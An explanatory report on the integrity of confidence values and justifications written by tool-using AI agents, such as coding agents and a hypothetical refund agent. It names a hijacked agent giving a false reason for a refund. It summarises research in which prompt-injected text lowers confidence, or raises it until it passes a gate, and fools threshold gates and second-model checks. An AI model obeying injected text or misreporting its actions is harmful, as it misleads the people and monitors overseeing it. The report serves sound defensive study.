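# The integrity of confidence values and explanations reported by tool-using AI systems

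## What do AI agents report about their own actions, and who relies on it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It can run commands on a computer, edit files, search the web, send messages or move money. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on a user's machine.

Along with an action, an agent often reports what a command does, why it is running it, what it plans to do, or how confident it is, as a number. People and programs use these reports to decide whether to allow the action. But the same model that chose the action also writes the report, after reading web pages, files and messages from other people, some of whom may want the action to go through. A report has integrity if it still means what it would have meant had nobody tampered with the model's input.

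### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. In an invented example, an online shop's support agent can refund customers through the function `refund(order_id, amount, confidence, reason)`. When a customer writes in, the harness builds the model's input from the shop's standing instructions, a list of available functions, the conversation so far and the new message. The model then returns a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.

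At this point no money has moved. OpenAI's *Local shell*, the documentation for a command-running tool, states that the programming interface only returns instructions, which the developer's own software then executes. A reviewer can therefore check a request before it is carried out. If the reviewer agrees, or if a rule in the harness lets such calls through without review, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the longer conversation and either makes another call or answers in words. In the setup described in Anthropic's *bash tool*, the application returns tool results in a user message, the same kind of message that carries what a user typed, which matters for prompt injection, discussed below.

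### What a schema guarantees

A tool call is one kind of structured output, which is model output forced into a fixed format, such as a record with named fields. A schema defines the format by listing the fields and giving each a type, and sometimes a range or a set of permitted values. In the shop's schema, `amount` must be a number, `confidence` a number between 0 and 1, and `reason` a piece of text. The harness can reject a call with the word "very" in the `confidence` field, but it can't use the schema to tell whether 0.31 or 0.97 is the better value, because both are valid. Any sentence is also valid as a `reason`.

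Claude Code's `ReportFindings` tool lets the model submit the results of a code review as a list. In an optional field, `level`, the model reports the review's effort level as one of five words from "low" to "max". Anthropic notes in its reference for the Agent SDK, a kit for building on Claude Code, that the software does not compare this value with the level at which the review ran, so a well-formed value may still be wrong.

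`level` is a model-authored field, meaning that the model generated its value. If the harness recorded the level at which the review actually ran, that would be a system-controlled field, because the model could not write it. The two can look identical on a screen. Developers can also add their own model-authored fields. Claude Code builds a `StructuredOutput` tool from whatever schema the developer supplies, so a developer can include a confidence field, and the model will fill it with a well-formed number.

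### The fields in Codex and Claude Code

Both makers publish the definitions of their tools, and both ask the model to describe or justify what it does.

| Agent and tool | Field | What the model should put there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, `shell_command` | `justification` | One sentence on why the command should run |
| Codex, `update_plan` | `explanation` | Optional text to go with a new version of the plan |
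| Claude Code, `Bash` and `PowerShell` | `description` | Optional account of what the command does |
| Claude Code, `Agent` | `description` | Short description of a task for a second agent |
| Claude Code, `ReportFindings` | `verdict` | "CONFIRMED" or "PLAUSIBLE", after a verification pass |

Codex uses the `justification` field when it requests wider permissions. It normally runs commands in a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that limits where a command can write and whether it can reach the network. In the tool definition in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model sets the `with_escalated_permissions` switch when a command needs to run without those limits, and only then fills in `justification` with a "1-sentence explanation of why we want to run this command". However, the schema requires only the command, so a request for wider permissions with no justification would still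 fit the format.

Claude Code's `description` field describes what a command does. Anthropic's reference for hooks (programs that a developer attaches to points in Claude Code's run) gives the example "Run test suite" for the command `npm test`. A reader who understands the command can check the description against it. A justification is harder to check because it depends on the task and on what led the model to the command. Claude Code's `Bash` tool also has a switch for leaving the sandbox, but no separate field for the reason.

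Neither shell tool has a numeric confidence field. The closest field in the table is `verdict`, which has two grades. The number in the shop's refund call is the kind of field a developer adds. Developers can do this freely for external tools that connect to Claude Code, because Anthropic leaves the arguments entirely to the tool's provider.

### Three numbers that go by the name of confidence

The number in the refund call is a reported confidence. The model writes 0.95 as text, just as it writes the order number, and putting it in a confidence field does not ensure that it is well calibrated. The number is useful if it is, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Among all the refunds that the agent marks 0.95, about 95 in 100 should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | reported confidence = *c*) = *c* for every value *c* that the agent uses.

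Token probability comes from the machinery underneath. A language model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything before it. For a string of several tokens, the probabilities multiply:

P(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ | input) = P(*t*₁ | input) × P(*t*₂ | input, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | input, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

When the shop's model chooses between the function `refund` and another that passes the case to staff, it might give `refund` a probability of 0.7. The harness can read that figure if the model's provider exposes it, and the model cannot write it. But the figure measures how likely this output was given the input, not how likely it is that the shop owes the customer money. Even a 0.95 that the model writes in the confidence field has its own token probability, perhaps 0.4, with most of the remainder spread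 over 0.9 and 0.98. Any text an attacker planted in the input can also affect these probabilities, because the model calculates them from the whole input.

A separate classifier, rather than the acting model, can also produce a score, such as the estimated chance that a proposed refund breaks the shop's policy. How useful the score is depends on the classifier's training and what the harness lets it see. If the classifier is another language model, its score can also be a token probability, but it comes from a different model answering a different question. Readers can therefore learn very little from "the system was 95 percent confident" unless they know which of these numbers it refers to.

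### Reasons, plans and written reasoning

Explanations also vary, mostly in when the model writes them and how much they cover. A reason field explains a single call. In the Codex definition, `justification` comes last, and in the refund call, `reason` comes after `amount`. A model that fills in the fields in that order has already chosen the action before it writes the reason. It may have worked out the same reason earlier, but the text in the field cannot have influenced the choice.

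A plan comes before the actions and covers several of them. Codex's `update_plan` tool keeps a plan as a list of steps that the model marks as pending, in progress or completed. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model investigates, writes a plan to a file and then calls the `ExitPlanMode` tool to ask the user for approval. According to Anthropic, this call is typically empty, and the harness reads the file and adds the plan's text and location before any hook sees the call. The harness therefore establishes where the text came from, but the model still wrote it. Until version 2.1.205, the call could also include the model's requests for permissions to carry out the plan, but Claude Code now ignores that field.

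Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that a model generates on its way to a decision. Because this text comes first, it can influence the decision, whereas a reason field at the end of the call cannot. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the decision, which coming first does not guarantee. The progress messages that Codex sends alongside its tool calls are closer to commentary that keeps the user oriented, though they are easy to mistake for reasoning. OpenAI describes them as "short, human-readable progress and intent snapshots", tuned to a sentence or two and due at least every six steps or ten tool calls.

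### Who reads the reports

Users read some of these reports when they decide whether to approve an action. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Codex also sends its approval requests to the user by default. With its usual settings, it works freely inside the project folder but asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A `justification` therefore accompanies the kind of request that waits for a decision. Someone who sees a long command and a one-sentence justification will probably read the justification first. People who must approve many prompts pay less attention over time, which is called approval fatigue, and they may then read nothing else.

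Automated rules also rely on reported confidence. A confidence gate raises an alarm or asks for review when confidence falls below a set value. For example, the shop might pay automatically at 0.9 or above and send everything else to staff. In Claude Code, a developer could put such a rule in a hook, which is code that can receive the name and arguments of a tool call before it runs and return "allow", "deny" or "ask" (which leaves the decision to the user). The hook can test any argument it receives, including one that the model made up.

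The remaining reader is an automated reviewer, a second model or classifier that decides whether a proposed action may run. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user. This agent reviews only actions that already needed approval. Under OpenAI's rules, it allows low-risk and medium-risk actions where policy permits, requires sufficient user authorization for high-risk ones, and denies critical ones. If the review process fails or times out, the action does not run. This works much like a threshold, except that the reviewer rates the risk instead of the agent proposing the action.

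Claude Code's auto mode has a comparable classifier, but Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the descriptions on its tool calls from the classifier's input, including any `description` that a person would read in an approval prompt.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in content the model reads, such as a web page, file or message, and that the model treats as an instruction. When it changes the model's decision to the one the attacker wants, the result is called a hijack. Anthropic lists prompt injection as one of four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, along with overeagerness, honest mistakes and the model pursuing its own goals.

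The weakness comes from how language models take in text. Instructions, questions and documents all arrive as a single sequence of tokens, and the labels that mark who wrote each part are tokens in the same sequence. A database, by contrast, can receive a query and a customer's name through separate channels, so the name never runs as a command, whatever it contains. A trained model tends to give some parts of its input more authority than others, but no mechanism in the model enforces this.

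According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex looks for files named AGENTS.md, in which a project keeps instructions for coding agents, and inserts each one as a user message before the user's actual request. OpenAI says it trained the model to follow these instructions closely. In most projects this is what the user wants, but it also means that anyone who can change such a file can write to the model in the user's role.

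In Claude Code, a legitimate message from the harness can look like an attack, and the model has to tell the two apart partly by their wording. When a hook adds information for the model, the harness wraps the text in a system-reminder tag and puts it into the conversation. If the text already contains that tag, the harness alters a character so that the tag cannot pass for a real one. Anthropic still advises developers to phrase the text as plain facts, because wording that resembles a system command can trigger the model's defences against injection. The model then shows the text to the user instead of using it.

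Defences against injection lower the risk, but the agent still receives all its input through one channel. Claude Code's auto mode scans tool results for signs of injection and, if it finds any, adds a warning for the agent in the same sequence of text. By default, Codex searches a stored index of the web instead of live pages, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

Back at the shop, suppose a customer bought a kettle for $60 and writes to complain that it came two days late. Shop policy allows $5 for that. The message also contains text meant for the model and not for the staff, and the model responds with

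`refund(order_id="K-1187", amount=60, confidence=0.96, reason="Item arrived damaged")`

The call fits the schema, and a gate set at 0.9 confidence approves the payment without human review. If a staff member had reviewed it, they would have read a short, ordinary reason. The call also doesn't show whether the amount came from the order record or the customer's message, unless the harness keeps provenance labels, which record each value's sources.

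The model wrote all four arguments. The order number and the amount determine what the payment system does, and the shop can check both against its own records. The confidence and the reason don't affect the payment, so if the shop deleted them, the same $60 would go to the same customer. They matter only to whoever decides whether to pay, which gives an attacker a motive to influence them. The injected text was already in the input when the model wrote them, so it could have influenced them, but it did not necessarily do so. An injection could get the model to propose the refund but leave the reported confidence at 0.5, in which case the gate would work as intended. It could also raise the confidence on a refund that the model was going to propose anyway.

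## Can injected text change the confidence a model reports?

The shop refunded $60 for a late kettle because the model reported a confidence of 0.96, above the threshold of 0.9. How much an injected message must change to get past such a threshold depends on the confidence the model reports when customers are honest. If it already reports 0.96 for most refunds, whether its decisions are right or wrong, an attacker doesn't need to change the number.

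### Calibration error

No log contains enough calls at exactly 0.95 to check calibration value by value, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

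Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the number of all answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf(b) is their average reported confidence. Suppose the shop's staff go back over 100 refund calls and decide which ones were right:

| Reported confidence | Calls | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
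| Below 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to just under 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 and above | 50 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14, so the agent's confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, but in this log the agent is overconfident in all three bins. The top bin matters most to the shop because the gate pays those 50 refunds without review, and 12 of them are wrong.

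Confidence values with a low ECE may still not be useful to a gate. An agent that is right on 70 refunds in 100 and writes 0.70 on every one has an ECE of zero, yet no threshold can separate its right decisions from its wrong ones. Papers therefore often also report AUROC, which in this setting is the chance that a random wrong answer has lower confidence than a random right one. The agent that always writes 0.70 scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

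### What models report when nobody interferes

Search tools make some agents more confident in their mistakes. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three set-ups of the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the first, the model answered from memory. In the second, a prompt gave it a tool, and in the third, reinforcement learning (training by reward) had also taught it to use the tool. For each set-up, they averaged the model's reported confidence over the same questions, those it got wrong in all three.

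On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 0.879 without search to 0.901 with it and 0.948 after training. On HotpotQA, where an answer needs facts from several documents, it rose from 0.859 to 0.967. Search also made the model more accurate overall (from 15.5 to 43.1 percent on Natural Questions), so some extra confidence was justified, but not in the answers it got wrong. With a Python interpreter, confidence in wrong answers to mathematics problems fell from 0.971 to 0.890 on MATH-500 and from 0.968 to 0.868 on problems from a 2024 competition.

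Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feedback. Code either runs or fails, while search returns noisy text that the model takes as support. If they are right, this matters for injected text, because search is also a main route by which an attacker's text reaches the model. However, a model with 3 billion parameters is much smaller than those behind commercial coding agents, so its exact figures may not carry over. Even its lowest average confidence, 0.859 on answers that were all wrong, is close to the shop's gate.

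Training can improve matters. One reward that the same researchers tested pays for a right answer and then subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence. With q for the reported confidence between 0 and 1, and *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

R = *y* − λ(q − *y*)²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, a right answer given with zero confidence earns 0, exactly as much as a wrong answer given with zero confidence, so the model may gain little by getting the answer right. Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a second reward that always pays more for a right answer than for a wrong one. Across three small Qwen models, their training cut ECE by up to 68 percent relative to the baselines. But the model learned from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, whose pages were not written to mislead it about the question at hand. Nothing in the reward teaches it to lower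 its confidence when the author of a page wants something from it.

*DualStake* (2026) applies similar training to deep research agents, which search and read over many steps, and has them report confidence in the evidence separately from confidence in the answer. A suspicious page could lower the evidence score, but the model produces that score after reading the page, so injected text could change it too.

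Larger models also avoid low numbers, even without an attacker. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that review scientific papers, found that most models put almost all their confidence ratings at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Ratings of 1 and 2 made up at most 0.2 percent for any model, including GPT-5, while human reviewers used the whole scale. The ratings also depended on the reviewing instructions. With one set, the Qwen model gave a 5 in 77 percent of cases, and with another it mostly gave a 4.

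### Searching for words that lower confidence

The most detailed study of attacks on reported confidence dates from July 2025. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem with a constraint:

minimise C(X̂, P) over all rewordings X̂, subject to Sim(X, X̂) > τ

X is the original question, P is the rest of the prompt, and C is the confidence the model writes. Sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, and the researchers rejected any rewording below 80 percent similarity. Without this constraint, an attacker could lower confidence by asking a harder question. The search needs only the model's written output, so it also works on commercial models whose token probabilities are private.

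Obadinma and Zhu applied four versions of the attack to the question, to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and to the worked example that shows the model how to answer. These versions made small changes to the text, such as synonyms, typing errors, and swapped or missing words, and kept the changes that lowered the reported confidence. Another type of attack added a short string of words to the system prompt, chosen to lower confidence on whatever question came next.

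They also asked for confidence in four ways:

- **Base:** the model gives an answer and a percentage.
- **Chain of thought:** it reasons first and gives both at the end.
- **Multi-step:** it gives a percentage for each step and another for the final answer.
- **Self-consistency:** it answers three times, and the software takes the most common answer and the average confidence.

The questions came from MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning). The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and a smaller set used Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o.

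The paper's headline result is a drop in average confidence of up to 30 percent. This comes from a single combination, the added string on Llama-3-8B with chain of thought, which lowered confidence by 29.5 points. Averaged over all datasets and ways of asking, the same type of attack lowered confidence by 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and only 1.6 for GPT-3.5. Random words about confidence lowered it by less than one point for both models. Rewording the question lowered it by an average of 5.8 points with synonyms and 7.6 with swaps and deletions, and by between about 4 and 7 points for the two larger models. An appendix reports a drop larger than the headline figure, from 92.4 to 51.8, when the system prompt was reworded for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA with chain of thought.

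These averages combine many questions that showed no change with some that showed a large one. Swaps and deletions lowered confidence on 42.5 percent of the questions, by 17.6 points on average. They had a stronger effect on the answers, changing 42 percent of the originally right ones and 74 percent of the originally wrong ones. In some combinations, they changed every originally right answer. The search stopped as soon as the answer changed, so many of the lower confidence values are for a different answer from the original.

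In a separate test, Obadinma and Zhu deleted the words of each question one at a time, starting with the most influential. Average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value, even after most of the question was gone. It changed so little partly because it had little to do with the question.

### Asking for a different number

An injected instruction can work without subtle rewording. Obadinma and Zhu also added twelve plain phrases to the prompt, one at a time. Some stated a percentage, and others asked for low, high, moderate or random confidence, or told the model to be over- or underconfident. The table gives the average confidence, in percent, for three of these phrases when they were placed in the user's question. The starting values are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

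| Model and way of asking | Start | Request for low confidence | Request for high confidence | Claim of full certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 87 | 26 | 96 | 98 |
| Llama-3-8B, chain of thought | 89 | 41 | 94 | 96 |
| Llama-3-8B, multi-step | 72 | 56 | 79 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5, base | 95 | 32 | 95 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 92 | 44 | 95 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step | 70 | 26 | 80 | 97 |

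A simple request for low confidence lowered the models' reported confidence by more than 60 points from baseline, far more than any optimised attack did. The increases look modest because confidence was already near the maximum, which Obadinma and Zhu give as a reason why attacks have less room to raise it.

However, a gate checks only whether the reported confidence passes a threshold. With the threshold at 90, a nine-point rise is enough to lift Llama-3-8B's base figure past it. GPT-3.5's base figure was already above the threshold. Its multi-step figure of 70 was low enough for a gate to hold back many answers, and the claim of certainty raised it to 97. The same claim had no effect on Llama-3-8B's multi-step figure, so an attacker couldn't count on it working with every model.

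The phrases also had less effect in the system prompt. GPT-3.5's base figure fell to 66 when the request for low confidence was there, compared with 32 when it was in the question. This difference matters when applying the result to prompt injection, because a model is supposed to do what its user asks. It has less reason to follow a sentence in a customer's email or on a web page, and developers train models to resist such instructions. However, some harnesses return tool results in the same kind of message as the user's own words, and these figures don't show how often a model would obey a request about confidence that arrived that way.

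### Defences that did not help

Obadinma and Zhu tested several defences against a variant of the added-string attack in which the string reads like normal prose. Two of the defences alter the prompt before the model reads it, to disrupt the attacker's wording. One paraphrases the prompt, and the other, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to it. Both also changed the reported confidence on clean prompts. SmoothLLM changed it on at least 71 percent of clean prompts in every test, and paraphrasing raised Llama-3-8B's confidence on StrategyQA by 25 points with no attack present. A gate placed after either defence would therefore receive different confidence values from those its designer tuned it on.

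A perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, missed most of the successful attacks in most cases, as did the scanning tool LLM-Guard. Asking for the confidence in a second step, without telling the model that the answer was its own, helped little. Confidence expressed in words such as "very certain" was about as vulnerable as confidence expressed as a percentage.

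All four models are old. By October 2026 OpenAI was several generations past GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Current models may be less likely to follow a stray request about confidence, or may follow it more precisely, but direct replications on current models are hard to find. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) shows that slight changes to an image can change a model's confidence without changing its answer, but it measures confidence from the model's internals rather than from what the model reports. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) likewise deals with token probabilities.

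### AI reviewers and the confidence field

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models in *Give a Positive Review Only*, a November 2025 study of text injected into scientific papers. They had AI models review a random sample of 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They hid text in the PDF files that a human reader wouldn't see but that the software passed on to the model. The reviewers were GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-Chat and two smaller open models. Each filled in a fixed form with an overall rating, three partial scores and its own confidence from 1 to 5.

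The paper breaks down the effect on confidence for one model and one injection. DeepSeek-Chat's average confidence rose from 4.07 to 5.00, so nearly every attacked review had the maximum confidence. The three partial scores also reached their maximum, the overall rating rose from 7.06 to 9.86 out of 10, and the written part of the reviews changed. The injected text asked for praise and acceptance but did not mention confidence, so an attacker can raise the confidence value without asking for it. Perhaps the model fills in the fields of a form so that they fit together, and a confidence of 3 would not fit a glowing review.

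The effect may differ between models. The injection that raised DeepSeek-Chat's rating by 2.80 points raised GPT-5's by 0.20, although a different injection raised GPT-5's by 1.24. In one published example, GPT-5 gave an 8 to an attacked paper that had averaged 5 without the attack, but reported a confidence of only 3. A confidence gate would catch this kind of hijack, though the example is a single review.

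Zhou and colleagues then told DeepSeek-Chat to look for injected text before scoring. It found the text in 99 of 100 papers, and the average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27, but 25 papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their clean rating. In one case the model identified the injected text and still gave the paper a 10, with a confidence of 5. Newer reviewers can still be influenced this way, at least in their scores. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found large score increases for several models on papers that had scored poorly without an attack.

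Neither of the two main attack studies involved tool calls. Obadinma and Zhu tested question answering and changed text that the model has good reason to trust. The paper reviews are closer to the refund call, since the injected text was in a document that the model had to read and the confidence went into a named field, but the form didn't lead to any action. The agents in *The Confidence Dichotomy* did call tools, but they reported confidence in a final answer, and the study measured overconfidence from ordinary search results. To learn what would happen at the shop, researchers would have to plant text in a tool result and compare the confidence reported on the next call with the confidence reported on the same call without the planted text.

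### Raised and lowered confidence

Raising a call's reported confidence above the shop's threshold lets it skip review. An attacker who wants one payment needs only one call above the threshold, which may take little or no manipulation if the agent is already overconfident. The damage is also hard to notice because staff never see the calls that pass.

Injected text that lowers an agent's confidence can send more calls to staff for review. In the log of 100 refunds, staff review 50. If injected text lowered confidence as often and as far as swaps and deletions did in Obadinma and Zhu's experiments, about 21 of the 50 calls that used to pass would drop from around 0.96 to around 0.78. They would join the review queue, which would grow to 71. Those rates come from exam questions and may not hold for refunds, but they give an idea of the scale. With 40 percent more calls to review, staff would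 have less attention for each one and would be more likely to approve a bad request among many harmless ones. The shop might also lower the gate to 0.75 to clear the backlog, which would let the attacker's own call through.

An attacker needs wider access to flood the queue than to get one refund past the gate. A customer's email affects only that customer's case, so the attacker would have to plant text somewhere the agent looks every time, such as a product page or a shared policy file. The added strings in Obadinma and Zhu's study could have this wider effect, because one string in the system prompt can affect every later question.

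In other systems, an item skips review when the model's confidence is low. Obadinma and Zhu describe a lawyer who uses a model to search earlier cases and reads only the ones the model marks as relevant with high confidence. Someone who can alter the case database could push the model's confidence in an important case below the threshold, and the lawyer would never read it.

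## Can a confidence threshold catch a hijacked decision?

Since a customer's message can change the confidence that the shop's model writes, a developer might apply the threshold to token probability instead. If injected text favours one answer and the rest of the input favours another, the original answer may keep some probability. The top probability would then be lower, which would reveal the hijack.

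In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested confidence thresholds on five systems that sort news articles by topic. On four of them, hijacked answers tended to be less confident than clean ones. But a threshold that raised few false alarms still missed more than half of the hijacks from a simple injected note, and nearly all of them when the note also claimed certainty.

### Where to put the threshold

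Some confidence gates use a fixed value. In *Human routing and eval*, from the documentation of Agno's framework for building agents, example code sends an invoice to a person if the model marked any field's confidence as "low", and otherwise writes it to the database. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking example from TypeSafe, the company behind a decision model called Jev, in which software approves a transfer if confidence is above 0.9 and defers if it is below 0.5.

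A developer who picks a fixed threshold doesn't know in advance how many harmless cases will go to review. Yao and colleagues instead sent 100 clean articles to each system and set the threshold so that at most 5 percent of the answers would raise a false alarm. This method needs no examples of attacks, so a developer can do the same with ordinary traffic.

### Five systems and 200 articles

Each system reads an article and picks one of four topics: World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. It returns a probability for each topic and no explanation. Three run on a provider's servers and answer through a programming interface (API). One of these is gpt-6-luna, which OpenAI offers for this kind of decision. The other two are the general language models Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, which the researchers told to reply with a single option letter. The last two systems, open-bosun and the NLI encoder,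 run locally. Open-bosun is an open decision model, and the NLI encoder is a classifier that scores how well each possible answer follows from the article.

The articles came from AG News, a public collection of news stories. For each of 200 articles, Yao and colleagues picked one wrong topic at random as the attacker's target. They wrote five kinds of text that name the target: an instruction to ignore the task, a fake system note, a label in a data format, a hashtag, and a notice that the system was being tested. They tried each kind before the article, after it, and in a separate notes field, which made 15 attacked versions per article.

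An attacked call is a hijack if the system picks the target and had not picked it for the clean article. The researchers left out articles whose clean answer was already the target. The attacked calls that remain are the eligible ones, and

hijack rate = hijacks / eligible calls

In one example, gpt-6-luna gave a sports article a probability of 1.00 for Sports. With a fake note at the end, it chose World at 0.80. Low confidence, which is 1 minus the top probability, therefore rose from 0.00 to 0.20. To measure how dependable this rise is, Yao and colleagues used AUROC, here with *s*ₕ for the score of a random hijacked answer and *s*꜀ for that of a random clean one:

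AUROC = P(*s*ₕ > *s*꜀) + ½ × P(*s*ₕ = *s*꜀)

They compared hijacks only with clean answers to the same articles, and weighted those so that both sides had the same mix.

| System | Clean accuracy | Hijack rate | AUROC of low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-6-luna | 84% | 24% | 0.90 |
| Kimi-K3 | 88% | 15% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 89% | 18% | 0.86 |
| NLI encoder | 90% | 30% | 0.90 |
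| open-bosun | 78% | 54% | 0.55 |

The attacks worked most often on open-bosun, where low confidence was hardly better than guessing at detecting hijacked decisions. But open-bosun's AUROC rises to 0.68 if each article counts once, regardless of how many attacks succeeded on it. The other four have AUROCs well above 0.5 with either counting method.

The researchers also tried other scores, including the gap between the two most probable topics and a follow-up question about whether the article matched the topic the system had just chosen. On AG News, these were at best slightly better than low confidence, and the follow-up question requires an extra query.

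### Why good ranking does not stop hijacks

Suppose a system answers 100 clean articles. Its top probability is 1.00 on 90 of them and between 0.5 and 0.7 on the other ten. Every hijacked answer has a top probability of 0.80. A random hijacked answer is less confident than a random clean one 90 percent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. But if the threshold may flag at most five of the 100 clean answers, it must be below 0.7, and every hijacked answer passes.

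The real systems behaved much like this invented one. AUROC compares the confidence of a hijacked answer with that of all the clean answers, most of which were close to certain on the three API-served models. The threshold depends only on the few least confident clean answers. On those models it was a top probability between 0.62 and 0.70, so the sports article that gpt-6-luna filed under World at 0.80 would have passed.

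Two further measures describe what gets past a gate:

missed share = hijacks that pass the gate / all hijacks

unflagged share = hijacks that pass the gate / eligible calls = hijack rate × missed share

The missed share measures only the gate's performance. The unflagged share also depends on how often the attack succeeds, so it suits comparisons between injected texts with different hijack rates.

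For the main test, Yao and colleagues used 200 new articles and the threshold from the 100 separate clean articles. The plain note is a fake editorial note that names the wrong topic. The certain note adds one sentence, written by hand without querying a model, with a claim that the topic is certain and a request to give it full probability. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | gpt-6-luna | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
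| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean answers that alarm | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hijack rate, plain note | 60 | 27 | 21 |
| Hijack rate, certain note | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Missed share, plain note | 67 | 51 | 70 |
| Missed share, certain note | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Unflagged share, plain note | 40 | 14 | 14 |
| Unflagged share, certain note | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The certain note made hijacks more common and more confident. The median top probability of a hijack rose from 0.68–0.79 with the plain note to 0.96–0.99 with the certain note. Certain-note hijacks still tended to have lower confidence than clean answers, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79 for separating the two, because most clean answers had top probabilities even closer to 1. On the two local systems, the gate missed 87 and 97 percent of hijacks even with the plain note.

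The plain-note figures are rough because a few unusual articles among the 100 can move the threshold a long way. When the researchers resampled the articles, the 95 percent intervals for the three API-served models together ranged from 21 to 100 percent missed. The estimates themselves ranged from 42 to 76 percent across this run and three others. The missed share was also not in the analysis plan the researchers fixed before collecting the data, which used the unflagged share to measure the gate.

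The certain-note result is much firmer. It also holds on the planned measure. The lowest missed share for that note on any API-served model was 92 percent, in a run that used a different threshold.

### The same rates in 10,000 calls

The following count applies gpt-6-luna's rates from the table to a hypothetical set of 9,000 clean calls and 1,000 attacked ones, all eligible.

| | Plain note | Certain note |
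| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms among 9,000 clean calls (4%) | 360 | 360 |
| Hijacks among 1,000 attacked calls | 600 | 990 |
| Hijacks that raise an alarm | 198 | 10 |
| Hijacks that pass | 402 | 980 |

Staff who checked these 558 alarms with the plain note would find a hijack in about one of every three, while with the certain note they would check 370 alarms and find ten hijacks. Attacked calls that did not become hijacks might raise alarms too, but there are only ten such calls with the certain note.

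Without an attack, all 10,000 calls would be clean and 400 would raise an alarm. Under the certain note, at most 380 would raise an alarm, even though 980 decisions would be wrong. A team watching the number of alarms for signs of trouble would therefore see slightly fewer than usual.

### What the injected text has to claim

Yao and colleagues varied the extra sentence to see which part mattered. On the API-served models, a bare claim of certainty raised the share of hijacks the gate missed to between 67 and 92 percent, and a general demand for confidence raised it to between 80 and 92 percent. The gate missed every hijack when the sentence claimed certainty, named the topic again and ruled out the others, even without mentioning probability. Filtering out requests about probability would therefore not make the gate effective again.

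Injected text could also move the probability toward a chosen level. In another test, the note asked for a specific probability for the wrong topic, from 0.5 to 1.0. On articles where the attack succeeded at every level, gpt-6-luna's median probability for that topic rose from 0.72 at the lowest request to 0.98 at the highest, and the other two models behaved similarly. This analysis was also unplanned, and for Kimi-K3 it rests on only 16 articles. Still, the main argument for using token probability instead of reported confidence is that the model cannot write the number itself, and this result weakens that argument because injected text could largely set the number in these tests.

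The effect was weaker when the note named the right topic. Even when the note asked for a probability of only 0.5 on this clear, correct answer, the average stayed at 0.957 or higher.

An attacker who can query the system might find text that works better than a handwritten sentence. The researchers searched 840 combinations of claims, demands, formats and positions for the text that made each system most confident in the wrong topic. The search added little on the API-served models because the certain note had left almost no room for improvement. Even with the gate set to flag 10 percent of clean answers, at least 99 percent of the eligible calls were hijacked and passed the gate.

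The problem was worse for Open-bosun, which gave its hijacked answers under the searched text a median probability of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for its clean answers. The AUROC fell to 0.20, so a confidence threshold on that system would flag honest articles before those containing the searched text.

### Asking a second model

A developer who no longer trusts one model's confidence might ask another model the same question and raise an alarm if the two disagree. This can catch mistakes that only one model makes, but it helps less if both read the same injected text.

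When a certain-note attack hijacked one API-served model, another API-served model given the same article also chose the attacker's topic 99 to 100 percent of the time. Rewording the question and reordering the options still produced the attacker's topic on every hijack. In both checks, the note led the second answer to the same topic as the first, so their agreement looked like confirmation.

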